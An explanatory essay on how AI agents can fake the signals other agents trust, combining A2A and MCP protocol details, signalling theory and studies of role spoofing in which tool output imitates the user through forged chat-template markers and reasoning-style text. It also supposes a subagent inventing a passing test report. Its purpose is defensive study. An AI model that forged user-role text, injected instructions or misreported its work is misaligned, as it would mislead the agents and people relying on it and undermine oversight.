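# How AI agents can fake the signals that other AI agents trust

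## What AI agents take on trust from one another

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools to search the web, query a database, run code or send email. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, shows it messages, runs the tools it calls and enforces its permissions. Agents increasingly work with other agents. An orchestrator splits up a job, hands the parts to other agents, called subagents, and uses their results. The orchestrator and a subagent may run inside one company's system, or a different firm may have built the subagent and run it on its own machines. In the second case, the orchestrator cannot see the model, tools or data behind the subagent.

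An orchestrator relies on what it can observe: a name, a self-description, the format of a message, a tool result, a review, a credential. Each of these is a signal, meaning anything observable that a receiver uses to judge a sender's identity, authority or quality. Signal mimicry means producing a trusted signal without the identity, authority or quality that the receiver infers from it. The term is just a descriptive label, and security researchers mostly write about impersonation, spoofing and prompt injection.

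Two open standards shape how agents connect. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to link AI applications with external systems, as Granados recounts in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). An MCP server offers a set of tools, and the model chooses among them. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets agents find one another and exchange tasks. According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), an agent uses MCP to reach a tool or data source and A2A to hand work to another agent. In an example from IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, a shop's inventory agent reads stock levels from a database through MCP, and when something runs low, an order agent uses A2A to buy more from the suppliers' agents.

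More than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Far fewer publish an agent card, the file in which an A2A agent describes its identity, skills and address. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) put the number at 65 in August, and a conforming client could read only ten of those cards. These figures suggest that agents still rarely meet unknown agents on the open web, though they do not measure use, because a company can use A2A privately without publishing a card.

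### One delegated task

Ghumare's running example is a planner agent that delegates finding a driving route to a vendor's agent it has never worked with. Suppose a user asks the planner for a driver and a toll-free route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport.

The request reaches the planner's model marked as coming from the user. The planner treats it as an instruction mainly because of that mark.

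Next the planner needs an agent that can plan routes. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives three ways to find one: fetch a card from a fixed address on the vendor's domain, look in a catalogue, or use a preconfigured address. The first relies on the domain name, the second on the judgement of whoever runs the catalogue, and the third on the planner's own operator. No standard registry exists, as Ghumare points out in the guide's second part, so a listing is as trustworthy as the catalogue it appears in.

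An agent's A2A card gives its name, the organisation behind it and a description of its skills, all written by the vendor. A2A attaches no fixed meanings to the skills, which are listed as names, tags and example requests. So either a model decides from that text whether the agent suits a task, or a developer writes a routing table by hand. Ghumare compares the example requests to product copy.

The card may also carry a digital signature, which the vendor computes from the card's contents and a private key that only the vendor holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key signed exactly these contents. If even one word of the card changes, the check fails. Signing is optional in A2A, and the specification only recommends that clients verify a signature before they trust a card. The Linux Foundation advertises signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity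 verification", but this overstates what a signature proves, because a stranger can also sign a card. Ghumare more carefully says that a valid signature shows that the card is intact, and that the planner must still decide whether to deal with the organisation behind the key.

When the two sides connect, the vendor's server presents a TLS certificate, the kind that web browsers check, to show that it controls its domain. The planner presents a credential, often a bearer token, which is a string of characters that a server accepts from whoever presents it. The planner obtains this credential outside A2A and sends it in the HTTP header of each request (Red Hat, 2025). The messages themselves don't identify the client or user, according to the A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*. Each message does carry a role, "user" or "agent", but the A2A Protocol's *Key Concepts in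 A2A* gives the role "user" to whatever the client sends, even when the client is another agent. The vendor's model may therefore receive the planner's request labeled "user", a word that elsewhere refers to a human.

While the vendor's agent works, the planner sees a task number and a state, such as "working" or "completed", that the vendor's side reports. The vendor's agent may call tools of its own through MCP, for example to check live traffic, and the planner does not see these calls. The agent picks tools by name and description, just as the planner picked the vendor. A tool can also come with annotations, for example that it only reads data. Model Context Protocol (2026) classes every annotation as a hint, which client software must treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. According to the specification, the protocol cannot enforce such rules itself, so developers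 have to build them in.

The vendor's agent can also pause and report that it needs authorisation, such as a human's approval for a destructive step. The planner may answer, refuse, or pass the request up to whoever gave it the job. Each party further up then decides based on an explanation passed up from below.

Finally, the route comes back as an artifact, A2A's term for a finished piece of work. The harness shows it to the planner's model as tool output. The model accepts the route as toll-free because the accompanying text describes it that way, and books the driver.

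Software can check the certificate, the token and the signature. Nearly everything else in this exchange, from the list of skills to the word "completed", is a claim that a model reads without such a check.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of text. For the planner, the harness assembles that sequence from the operator's instructions, the user's request, the vendor's card, the descriptions of available tools and the route that came back. Chat formats insert markers to separate the speakers, but the markers are also part of the sequence. The model learns in training to give some passages more authority than others, but no mechanism inside it guarantees that it will do so.

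A server checks a bearer token before any model reads the request, and if the token is wrong it refuses the request, however persuasive the message. But nothing similar checks a sentence inside the route that begins "the user has also asked for". The model receives it as more text next to the user's real words, and has to judge from wording, position and format which to follow. One of the first questions for developers in Google's introduction to agent security is whether an agent can clearly tell trusted user input from untrusted material in its surroundings.

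Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker places text in material that a model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, so that the model follows it as an instruction. In role spoofing, a form of prompt injection, the text also appears to come from a more trusted source, such as the user. An agent card can carry an injection too, because the client's model reads it when choosing which agent to hire. Ghumare advises developers to treat every card as untrusted input.

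Encryption and tokens can establish which server sent a block of text, but not who wrote each sentence in it. An honest vendor's agent may well pass on sentences from a page it read earlier.

### Four things that can go wrong

The simplest failure is a false identity, in which an agent impersonates a vendor by copying its name and description. A check against the real vendor's domain or signing key would expose the agent, but only if the planner's harness runs the check and already has the correct domain or key.

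Content can also seem to come from someone who didn't write it, even when every agent is who it claims to be. The vendor might return a genuine route with a sentence in the middle that looks like the user wrote it. If the vendor signed the whole result, the signature would verify, because the vendor's agent did send it.

Identity checks also miss false claims of quality or endorsement. The vendor can give its true name and still advertise live traffic data it does not have, or quote praise from customers who do not exist. To catch this, the planner needs evidence about performance, such as a trial job, a second source, or a review from somebody it has reason to believe.

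Finally, a genuine signal can be used in a way its owner did not intend. Someone who copies the planner's bearer token can order work in the planner's name. This is close to false identity, since a server that sees only the token will treat the thief as the planner. Misuse can also happen without theft. OpenAI's guidance on agent security for companies describes an agent that pays approved invoices and comes across a subscription renewal. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask about it. Conventional software would stop, because its rules do not cover the case. The agent may infer that the renewal supports its task and try to pay, with valid access to the payment system and within its spending limit. A check that only verified the credential would allow the payment. OpenAI recommends tying the agent's authority to the task and requiring independent approval for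 anything beyond it.

### Who does the faking

The right defence against a false signal depends on where the signal comes from. An attacker may build an agent specifically to send false signals. That agent only has to get the planner to choose it, and does not need to break into anything. Its weakness is its lack of history, which makes known keys, curated catalogues and small trial jobs effective against it.

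An honest agent that an attacker has hijacked, for instance through prompt injection, is harder to spot. Its name, certificate and token are valid, and its partners have good reason from past dealings to believe it. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) name message injection and impersonation as a channel of attack that opens up when agents work together, and warn that one compromise can spread through the other agents without anyone's knowledge. To contain this spread, AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* recommends separate zones in which agents take instructions only from authorised coordinators, because in a flat network every affected agent has a direct path to every other. Zones limit the damage, but agents will still obey a coordinator that the attacker has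 taken over.

An agent can also fake a signal without an attacker. For example, an orchestrator might accept code only with a test report, and a subagent that cannot get the tests to pass might report a successful run that never happened. The subagent's credentials are genuine and it has read no malicious text, so neither a credential check nor a filter for injected instructions would catch the false report. The orchestrator needs a record that the subagent cannot write, such as the harness's log of which tests ran.

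### What researchers call these things

Published vocabularies divide the subject differently, and Cisco's is one of the more detailed. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, sort attacks on AI systems under 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The objective "Masquerading / Obfuscation / Impersonation" includes a subtechnique called Trusted Agent Spoofing. They define it as "masquerading as a legitimate agent or MCP-registered service" to inject instructions, responses or outputs that other agents, services or users treat as trusted. Its methods include name collisions, spoofed credentials or signatures, fake tool registrations and interception of traffic between agents. In their example, anyone can register a tool name, and an attacker registers a tool under the name of a legitimate database query tool. Agents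 that rely on the name alone call the attacker's version, which can then steal data or manipulate queries.

This definition combines false identity and false origin, and it overlaps with neighbouring entries. Communication Compromise, a separate objective, also covers impersonating users and agents, as well as tampering with tool calls and responses. Prompt injection belongs to a third objective, Goal Hijacking. An agent that poses as a colleague and includes an instruction in its reply could therefore fall under all three. Chang and colleagues also define objectives as the aims of an adversary, so the subagent that invents a test report unprompted has no obvious place among these entries.

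*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) groups the threats differently. It sorts 193 threats into nine categories, with separate ones for Injection, Identity and Provenance, and Trust Exploitation. The list began as about 1,700 candidate threats that a generative model drafted and an expert then reviewed, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that each threat has occurred.

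Research effort is also uneven. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 on the security of language-model agents. About 66% dealt with what they call the perception layer, which covers prompt injection, jailbreaking (getting a model to drop its safety rules) and inputs altered to mislead the model. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.9 to 1.

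## When a signal can be believed: signalling theory

An employer reading job applications has much the same problem as the planner reading a stranger's agent card. Applicants know how good they are and the employer doesn't, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be good. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when an employer can still learn something from what an applicant shows.

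Spence uses "signals" for attributes that people can change with time, effort or money, such as education, and "indices" for attributes they cannot control, such as age. By this definition, a software agent has few indices, because its operator can change its name, its description and even the model behind it. Its past record would be an index if a buyer could be sure which agent it belonged to.

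### Separating and pooling

Spence's numerical example has two equally large groups of applicants. Members of one group are worth 1 to the employer and members of the other are worth 2. A unit of education costs the weaker group 1 and the stronger group one half, and it adds nothing to anyone's productivity. The employer pays 2 to applicants who have at least a certain amount of education and 1 to the rest.

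Reaching the bar therefore raises the wage by 1. If the bar is between 1 and 2 units, weaker applicants would have to spend more than 1 to reach it, so they don't, while stronger applicants can reach it for less than 1, so they do. The employer then finds that educated workers are more productive and has no reason to change the rule. This is called a separating equilibrium because the groups behave differently, which lets the employer use the signal to tell them apart.

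In a pooling equilibrium, both groups behave alike. Suppose the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is a weak applicant, and pays everyone else the average, 1.5. Weaker applicants spend 0.4 to gain 0.5, and stronger ones spend 0.2 for the same gain. Everybody gets the education, so the employer learns nothing from it, but any applicant who skipped it would be worse off. Similarly, vendors might all keep buying a security badge because buyers would suspect any vendor without one.

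Separation can also leave both groups worse off. If nobody got any education, everyone in this example would earn 1.5. If the education bar is above 1, the weaker applicants earn 1, and the stronger ones keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education.

### A worked example

When a receiver only has to decide whether to trust a sender, a signal separates honest senders from mimics if it costs honest senders less than the receiver's trust is worth to them and costs mimics more than that trust is worth to them.

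Suppose a vendor gains 100 if an orchestrator trusts its agent with a job, and the orchestrator first asks for a trial job. A competent vendor spends 20 on the trial. An incompetent one would have to pay people to do the work by hand, at a cost of 150. The competent vendor nets 80, while the incompetent one would lose 50, so only the competent vendor takes the trial, and a pass is good evidence of competence.

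Once the answers to the trial leak, an incompetent vendor can pass at a cost of 1 and come out 99 ahead, which is more than the honest vendor gains. Both vendors then take the trial and pass.

The orchestrator has to rely on how common honest vendors are in general. Suppose it gains 10 from trusting an honest vendor and loses 90 from trusting a mimic. If a share *h* of vendors is honest, its expected gain from trusting one is 10*h* − 90(1 − *h*) = 100*h* − 90, which is positive only if more than 90% of vendors are honest. If 85% are honest, the orchestrator should turn every vendor away, even though most deserve trust. The threshold equals the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, so it is higher for jobs where a mistake does more harm.

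In *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, Przepiorka and Diekmann derive a threshold of this kind for a game in which some partners want a long relationship and others would rather cheat once. Below the threshold, a signal that only long-term partners can afford makes people better off overall, because without it nobody would trust anybody. Above it, people do better overall by trusting everyone and saving the cost of the signal.

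Przepiorka and Diekmann tested the model in laboratory experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland. Most of their predictions held up, but the central one, that an opportunity to signal would raise the overall level of trust, did not. Under some conditions, the opportunity lowered trust. They attribute this to the many participants who honoured trust even though they had a selfish reason to cheat. An orchestrator whose partners are nearly all honest, perhaps because one company runs them, may likewise lose more by demanding proof than by occasionally trusting a mimic.

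### Cheap talk

Most of an agent card is prose, and a vendor can write "expert in route planning" at no expense, whether or not it is true. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative, to the extent that the sender and receiver want the same thing.

A version of their example shows how much information can still get through. A vendor's skill is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer wants to give it work of exactly matching difficulty. The vendor would like work that is 0.1 harder, because harder work pays better. Exact reports are then useless, since a vendor with skill 0.5 would report 0.6 and the buyer would learn to discount it. But the buyer can believe two coarser messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The buyer answers the first with work of difficulty 0.15 and the second with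 work of difficulty 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A vendor with skill 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between those offers, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Weaker vendors prefer the first offer, and stronger vendors prefer the second.

The wider the gap between what the two sides want, the less they can communicate. Once the vendor wants work that is at least 0.25 harder than the work the buyer wants to give it, no message helps. A mimic that wants the job regardless of its skill is past that point, so its self-description should carry no weight.

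Lying sometimes has consequences, though. Streb and Torrens (2010), in *Meaningful talk*, model a buyer and a seller for whom words have a conventional meaning and misusing them carries a penalty. With this penalty, the equilibria in which talk conveys nothing disappear from the negotiation stage of their model. So plain words can become signals if somebody or something penalizes misrepresentation.

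### Costs before and costs after

Biologists developed a similar theory. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is a believable sign of fitness because it is a handicap. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) explains that a huge tail takes energy to maintain and makes the bird easier prey, so only a very fit peacock can sustain one. Alan Grafen formulated the argument mathematically in 1990. In his model, the signal is honest only if a bigger ornament burdens a weak male more than a strong one.

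The peacock bears the burden of its signal in advance. Marsili contrasts this with penalties that follow a false signal, as among sparrows. Some sparrows have a dark patch of feathers that shows dominance and saves them from fighting. Growing a large patch is easy, but other sparrows harass, fight or exclude a bird whose patch is misleading. Chandrasekharan (2002), who applies signalling theory to software agents, calls the sparrow example controversial, but the argument about penalties doesn't depend on it.

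In the worked example, a penalty can repair the leaked trial. A mimic spends 1 to gain 100. Suppose the orchestrator later catches half the mimics and fines each of them 200. The expected fine is 100, which brings a mimic's expected cost to 101. Even if a mimic keeps its 100 when caught, it loses 1 on average and does better to stay away. The fine must be larger if the orchestrator catches fewer mimics. If it caught only one in ten, the fine would have to exceed 990.

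Mistaken fines can also drive away honest vendors. An honest vendor is 80 ahead before any fines, so it would give up on the trial if the orchestrator wrongly imposed the 200 fine more than 40% of the time.

A penalty also has to fall on someone who minds it. Chandrasekharan points out that jail and ostracism deter people because they are unpleasant, and that the same threats would not work on a robot. On this view, people are ultimately accountable for what an agent does, so the penalty has to fall on an operator. An operator that can replace a disgraced agent with a newly registered one at little cost is not penalised much.

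Senders can also spread a claim in a way that lets them deny having made it. Marsili gives the example of a repost on social media, where the person who shared the claim can say that the words were somebody else's. An agent that relays a sentence from a web page can give the same excuse, and the excuse may well be true.

The sparrows bear on a long argument about Zahavi's principle, which Chandrasekharan summarises as the claim that only costly signals are reliable. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a signal can be free to send honestly and still be reliable, as long as faking it is costly. If the trial job cost a competent vendor nothing and an incompetent one 150, it would separate them just as well and save the competent vendor 20. A trial that cost every vendor the same would not separate them, because all of them would take it at 50 and none would at 150.

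In a review of recent criticism of the handicap models, Chisausky worries that researchers outside the field now believe the handicap hypothesis is logically invalid, and rejects that conclusion. The weaker condition is more useful for designing a check on agents, because the check can require almost no effort from honest agents as long as faking it requires a lot.

### How many mimics a signal can carry

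In 1862 the naturalist Henry Walter Bates described edible butterflies in the Amazon that closely resemble foul-tasting species, which birds avoid. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry. *Deception as mimicry* gives a more familiar example, the harmless dronefly, which has stripes like a honeybee's.

Mimicry becomes less effective as it spreads. Birds learn whether to avoid striped insects by eating some, and they leave them alone when nearly all of them sting. If most were harmless, a hungry bird would do well to try one, and the stripes would protect neither the droneflies nor the bees.

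In the worked example, the change is abrupt. Among 900 honest vendors, 99 mimics can pass the leaked trial and each come out 99 ahead. If a few more join them, the honest share drops below 90%. Orchestrators that know about the drop then stop trusting anyone who passes, so the mimics lose the 1 they spent and the honest vendors lose their 20. But this limit on mimicry works only if receivers find out. A bird notices at once whether it has eaten a bee, while an orchestrator that never discovers a faulty result has no reason to become more careful.

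Receivers can also check a signal before they trust it, and how often they check depends on how many mimics they expect. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models this as a game between mimics and their targets. In equilibrium, the amount of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on the mimics' own preferences.

For example, suppose a check costs the orchestrator 0.9 and exposes every mimic, who then gets no job and pays the fine of 200. A check saves the orchestrator 90 whenever the vendor is a mimic, so checking is worthwhile if more than 1% of vendors are mimics. Above 1%, orchestrators check everyone and the mimics leave, while below 1%, orchestrators stop checking and the mimics return. In equilibrium, 1% of vendors are mimics and orchestrators check about a third of vendors, which is just enough to make mimicry unprofitable.

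If the mimic's prize rises from 100 to 1,000, orchestrators have to check about 83% of vendors to keep mimicry unprofitable, but the share of mimics still settles at 1%. If the orchestrator's loss rises from 90 to 900 instead, the share falls to 0.1%, because checking is now worthwhile even when mimics are very rare. Halving the price of a check would halve the share of mimics. A check that missed half of the mimics would double their share from 1% to a still low 2%. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* likewise finds that moderately accurate detection may keep mimicry quite rare, even when the stakes are as high as in a genocide.

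### Trusting the signs of trust

Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta brought these ideas together in 2001 in an account of how people decide whom to trust. They distinguish two problems, which Cook describes in *Trust in Society*. The primary problem is whether to trust a person to do a particular thing. People can't see honesty or competence, so they rely on visible signs of them, which raises the secondary problem of whether to trust the signs.

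In an example Chandrasekharan takes from their work, a smile fails the test because a wicked uncle, who smiles to seem well-meaning, can do it as easily as a benevolent uncle, who is sincere.

Signs of identity are more reliable. If I can recognise the person who repaid me last year, I don't have to read honesty from a face, and a stranger may find it hard to imitate the marks I recognise that person by. Software can check whether an agent is the one that was honest before far more reliably than it can judge whether an agent is honest. But the check is only as useful as the agent's history, and a newcomer has none. Identity can also mean membership of a group, and then, as Chandrasekharan notes, the same reasoning produces stereotypes and prejudice.

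Societies deliberately create signs that help people decide whether to trust strangers. Chandrasekharan's example is a police uniform, which lets people accept a man with a gun in a marketplace without studying him further. The uniform is believable because officers work to earn it and anyone else who wears it risks severe punishment. Certificates for software agents follow the same principle. A third party has to issue them, because an agent's own assurance that its claims are true would itself need checking.

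An agent can check some evidence without trusting its issuer. With proof-carrying code, which Chandrasekharan credits to George Necula and Peter Lee, a program comes with a proof that running it will not violate the receiver's safety policy, and the receiver checks that proof. A dishonest sender gains nothing from attaching a false proof. In 2002 such proofs covered things like access to data and use of resources, and none could show that an agent would do a delegated job well.

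### When imitation becomes cheap

Careful writing used to take weak candidates more effort than strong ones, so it helped readers tell them apart. Language models have reduced that difference in effort. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, cite two studies of the effect. In one, at a British university, examiners missed 94% of exam answers written by AI, and those answers scored higher than the real students' answers. The other found that the link between the quality of a cover letter and the chance of a callback fell by half after an AI writing tool was introduced, and that employers gave more weight to work histories.

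Pooling is one possible outcome, and separation that requires more effort is another. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, weaker workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. This raises the standard that stronger workers must meet to stand out, but employers can still tell everyone apart. Unless AI is very cheap, the strongest workers end up working harder than they did before AI existed.

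*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) adds a second kind of evidence, such as a supervised work trial, which AI is less able to replace. Able applicants use this evidence first, and turn to polished documents only if the employer cannot supervise enough trials to deter imitators. In some cases, however, a higher required minimum of this second kind of evidence leads the AI provider to sell to weaker applicants instead of stronger ones, and the employer learns less.

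Both results are theoretical, and Vaccari assumes that able applicants have their greatest advantage in hard evidence. The leaked trial shows how that assumption can fail. A trial is hard evidence about an agent only as long as the vendor cannot obtain the answers or secretly send the task to a better agent.

### A label, a token and a signature

Some of the signals that agents exchange meet the separating condition and others do not. The simplest signal is a text label, such as a line stating that a message comes from the user. Like a smile, it takes no effort for either an honest sender or a mimic to produce, so a reader should infer nothing from it unless software that the mimic cannot write to has added it.

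A bearer token is also nearly free to use for anyone who has it. A long random string is practically impossible to guess, so a mimic's cost is whatever it takes to steal the token or get someone to reveal it. If that cost is 150 and the token is good for a single job worth 100, theft costs more than it gains and the token separates. But a thief can use a stolen token until it expires. Over ten such jobs, the theft costs 15 per job and brings in 100 each time. An early expiry date and narrow permissions restore separation by reducing what the thief can gain, while the cost of theft stays the same.

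To forge a signature, a mimic needs the private key. Other things being equal, a private key is harder to obtain than a token, because the key's owner never sends it to anyone, while a token goes to every server that has to check it and can leak from any of them. Verifying signatures, however many, doesn't help a receiver forge one. But a stolen key can sign any number of messages, so the arithmetic of repeated use still applies.

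Each of these signals is reliable evidence only of the particular thing that a mimic would find hard to fake. A valid signature is evidence that the signer holds the key, but not that the vendor is competent.

An attacker who has hijacked an honest agent can use its token or key at the honest sender's price.

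## Tool output that passes for the user

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) got text inside a tool's output to pass for the user's words in every model they tested. They succeeded even though the harness adds the markers that identify the speaker, which should make those markers harder to fake than a label that any sender can write. A subagent's reply often reaches the orchestrator as tool output, so the problem also affects agents that only deal with other agents.

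### How a chat template marks the speaker

Before text reaches a model, a program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector, which is a long list of numbers. A chat template is the set of rules that the harness or server uses to turn a conversation into one sequence of tokens. In a typical template, each message starts with an opening marker and a word for the role, such as "user" or "tool", and ends with a closing marker.

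The markers are usually reserved tokens, vocabulary entries that only the template is supposed to insert. If the vendor's agent from the earlier example returns a route whose text includes the characters of the opening marker, the tokenizer should split them into several ordinary tokens. The imitation then looks the same as a real marker in a log, but the model receives different tokens.

The role after the last reserved opening marker therefore identifies the speaker. Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, needs only two layers to find that role. In the terms of signalling theory, the reserved token is a signal that the harness can send without effort and that someone who can only supply text cannot send at all.

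Some software removes this protection. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM, a common program for running models, converts marker text inside a tool result into the real reserved token. A tokenizer setting prevents this, but only for tokens that a model's configuration declares special. For 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, the setting does not cover the tokens that mark tool output.

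Zhan and colleagues also measured how much the reserved token matters by giving models the same injected text with the forged markers encoded either as reserved tokens or as ordinary ones. They controlled for the extra tokens that ordinary encoding needs. In three of four families of downloadable models, ordinary encoding lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the reduction was only 8 points, because the model still recognised the forged turn from its text while reasoning. When they suppressed the reasoning, the reduction grew to 50 points. Correct tokenization helps, but the Qwen3-8B result shows that a model may still accept forged markers encoded as ordinary tokens.

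### What the user's role is worth

The user's role is worth imitating because developers train models to obey the user. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. It proposed that models give the highest priority to the application developer's system message, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs and finally tool outputs.

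To teach GPT-3.5 Turbo this ranking, they generated two kinds of examples. For instructions that agree, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. They trained it to ignore every instruction in a tool's output. Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks, which the training data did not include, improved by more than 30%. The model also refused some harmless requests.

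OpenAI currently ranks instructions by source in the order system, developer, user, tool, according to its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026). The company now trains models on deliberately simple instruction conflicts that a short program can grade, partly because model judges make mistakes. This training raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 0.76 to 0.91 on one benchmark of conflicts between developer and user. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels.

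A hierarchy determines which role should take priority, but the model still has to work out which role a passage belongs to. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement because training gives text under a privileged label more influence. Role spoofing exploits the hierarchy without breaking it. The more reliably a model puts its user first, the more an attacker gains by passing for the user, and the training doesn't make the imitation any harder.

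### Measuring the imitation

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, measured how much a forged chat template adds to an ordinary prompt injection. They used AgentDojo, a test environment where an agent does office tasks and some of its tool results contain an attacker's request. Across six open models, plain injections succeeded 5.18% of the time on average, while injections formatted to look like a chat template succeeded 32.05% of the time. Templates copied from open models often worked on closed models whose templates are secret. The forgery made less difference for some models, including Grok-2, whose own template separates roles only lightly.

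These success rates depend both on whether the model mistakes the text for the user's and on whether it would do what the text asks. A model may refuse to forward a security code no matter who asks. Edelman and colleagues separated the two factors by measuring how often each model carried out the same malicious task when the real user asked for it. For each model, they drew more than a hundred random pairs of a user task and a malicious task from AgentDojo's workspace tasks. In the control runs, the user requested the malicious task after the user task was done. In the other runs, the request appeared only in the tool output, in text laid out as if the tool had finished and the user had written again. The last column gives the rate at which the model carried out the malicious task in these runs, divided by the rate in the control runs.

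| Model | Real user asks | Tool output imitates user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest ratio and the second-lowest rate of doing what the attacker wanted. It refused most of these tasks, but about equally often whether the request came from the user or the imitation. Its ratio is above 100%, which Edelman and colleagues attribute to chance.

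They also built a testbed in which the user's task and the attacker's come from the same pool, so the model cannot tell them apart by subject. Its 24 tasks cover bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. In each, the agent looks something up and then takes one action. No two tasks call for the same action with the same details, so it is clear whose task the agent did. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro did the attacker's task rather than the user's more than 95% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 72.5% of the time, but its ratio on AgentDojo was 96.3%, so the lower figure here is weak evidence that it resists these attacks in general. The two tests covered the same models, except that Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3 Pro in this one.

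All of these figures assume that the attacker's text reaches the model exactly as written, which favors the attacker. Many harnesses escape tool output, rewriting line breaks, quotation marks and similar characters as codes, so that a forged message no longer looks like a separate message. The attacker in these tests still could not insert reserved tokens, but could copy the layout around them perfectly.

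Edelman and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with escaping for two of the models. With YAML, AgentDojo's default format, the ratio for GPT-5.4 fell to 86.6%, and the attack on Claude Opus 5 did not succeed. With JSON, another common format, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. The assumption therefore inflates the headline figures, but escaping is not a dependable defence. The choice of format can also matter a great deal for a particular model. The effect of escaping on the other four models is unknown.

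The results of Edelman and colleagues also seem to conflict with those of Zhan and colleagues, who found that forged markers lost most of their effect without the reserved tokens. The two studies used different models and different forgeries. Edelman and colleagues combined a false layout with a plausible continuation of the conversation, which may have made their imitation more convincing.

### Why models go by style and layout

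In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. They built role probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role the model is assigning to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text placed under different role markers, so the probes could learn only what the markers change.

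Ye and colleagues then relabelled real users' messages as tool output. In four open models, the probes still gave "user" an average probability of 76% to 88%, and "tool" at most 20%. The researchers call this role confusion, meaning that text that sounds like it came from a given role gets that role's authority.

The probe readings also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues put one request to send out a secret file in 212 different framings, some of which just stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the request succeeded 2% of the time where the "user" reading was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This leaves open whether the confusion causes the obedience, because a framing that raises the reading might also make the request more persuasive in some other way. *Role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable* re-examined the question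 on a single consumer graphics card and could not reach a clear answer.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that writing style causes the effect. Text written in the style of a model's private reasoning got models to comply with harmful requests 61% of the time. The rate fell to 10% when a second model reworded the same arguments to remove that style.

Edelman and colleagues think style is only half of the explanation, and forged message markers are the other half. They showed models a conversation and asked whether the message containing a given snippet was a tool result. In one version, a single message held the contents of several real messages with no markers between them, so only the style was misleading. In the other, the messages were random web text, so only the forged markers were misleading. Style hardly ever misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but forged markers did. GPT-5.4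 was more vulnerable to style. The comparison between models is rough because the answers changed with the wording of the question, but it helps explain why a forgery that combines both cues works on so many models.

This probably happens because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to rely on the right cue. In a normal conversation, the reserved token, the role word, the layout and the style all indicate the same speaker. A model that relies on any of them gets nearly every training example right, and its mistake appears only when someone makes the cues indicate different speakers.

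Wang, Jiang and colleagues had already reported shortcuts of this kind in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025). Their fine-tuned models often identified roles by the type of task or by how close the text was to the beginning of the input. Adding training examples to counter one shortcut generally left another to fix.

Edelman and colleagues reproduced the process in a simple setting by training small two-layer networks on artificial conversations in which users and tools draw their words from different distributions. The first stage of training used mostly unmarked text, with some conversations that had ordinary tokens as markers. The second stage used reserved markers throughout. After the second stage, a tool message full of user-like words misled the network, but forged markers alone did not.

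In the third stage, the network was trained not to rely on vocabulary, using tool messages that sounded like the user and user messages that sounded like tool output. It learned to disregard the words, but forged markers now misled it. Combining forged markers with user-like words had worked before this training and worked almost as well after it. No example in the last two stages contained a forged marker, so the network had not been taught to tell real markers from forged ones.

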